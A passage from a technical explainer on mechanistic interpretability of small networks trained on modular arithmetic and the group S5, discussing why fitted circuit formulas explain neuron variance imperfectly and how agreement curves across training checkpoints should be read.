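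ReLU multiplication is imprecise. The four-neuron formula that multiplies two signs also works if either number is 0. For other numbers, it returns the smaller absolute value with the correct sign, instead of the product. For 0.5 and 0.8, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.4.

But this doesn't explain why S₅ fits so much worse. Rotation matrices are full of numbers other than −1, 0 and 1, so modular addition should have the same problem. The algorithm's predicted terms explain on average 90% of the neurons' variance for addition modulo 113 and 89% for S₅, so the neurons also look about equally imprecise in both cases.

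A more likely reason is that the network has more freedom with S₅. In a ρ-set circuit, the logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which for addition is c − a − b. At a given frequency, the logits can therefore only be a mixture of one cosine and one sine, and the sine doesn't help because it raises the logits of wrong answers on one side of the right one. For the standard representation of S₅, the logits can combine 16 matrix entries in many ways that all give the right answer the highest logit, and the character is just one of them.

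In the 25-neuron network, the FVE depends on the choice of numbers for the five places. It is 53% when the numbers are evenly spaced and about 25% when four of the five are almost equal, although the correct answer still has the highest logit on every pair, by a smaller margin. If the network contains many copies of the circuit with the numbers in different orders, the FVE approaches 100%. Fitting all 16 matrix entries instead of only the character would show how much of the residual comes from this freedom. If most of the residual disappears, the network is using the standard representation differently from how the formula assumes.

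Modular subtraction is a different kind of exception. In theory it is no harder than addition, since a network can treat b as −b and then add. Chughtai and colleagues note that for any group, combining a with the inverse of b only requires rearranging the embedding of b. But Furuta and co-authors, who trained transformers on several modular operations in 2024, found that the key frequencies alone are not enough to preserve performance on subtraction. This may be partly because a network that uses one embedding for both inputs can't simply rearrange it for b. In such a network, an agreement curve based on the key frequencies would leave out something that performance depends on.

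### What this means for a checkpoint halfway through training

An agreement curve shows when a pattern appeared in the outputs, but different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. In the main S₅ run, the similarity for the standard representation rose at about epoch 50,000. That date is the same whether the neurons were multiplying matrices, testing for cosets or using a ρ-set. The cause of the early rise in the sign similarity is clearer, because all three groups of researchers agree on how these networks multiply signs.

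The curve can also change when the network replaces one working mechanism with another. If a network switched from the pizza to the clock, its FVE could rise from 81% to 100%, which would look like the last part of circuit formation or cleanup on a plot. On S₅, changing the numbers assigned to the cosets could raise or lower the FVE by tens of percentage points without affecting any answers. A late rise in agreement is therefore weak evidence of cleanup unless the residual on held-out pairs also shrinks in a way that the alternatives can't explain.

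For modular addition, fitting the weights separately for each gap at every checkpoint would show such a switch without looking inside the network. For S₅, researchers can plot how closely the neurons' inputs follow cosets, as Stander and colleagues did, next to the logit similarity. If both change at the same time, a coset or ρ-set circuit becomes a more plausible source of the logits. The proofs of Wu and colleagues could also be applied to every checkpoint, but they would probably guarantee nothing until late in training, because the real network differs too much from the idealised one as long as memorised answers add to the logits.
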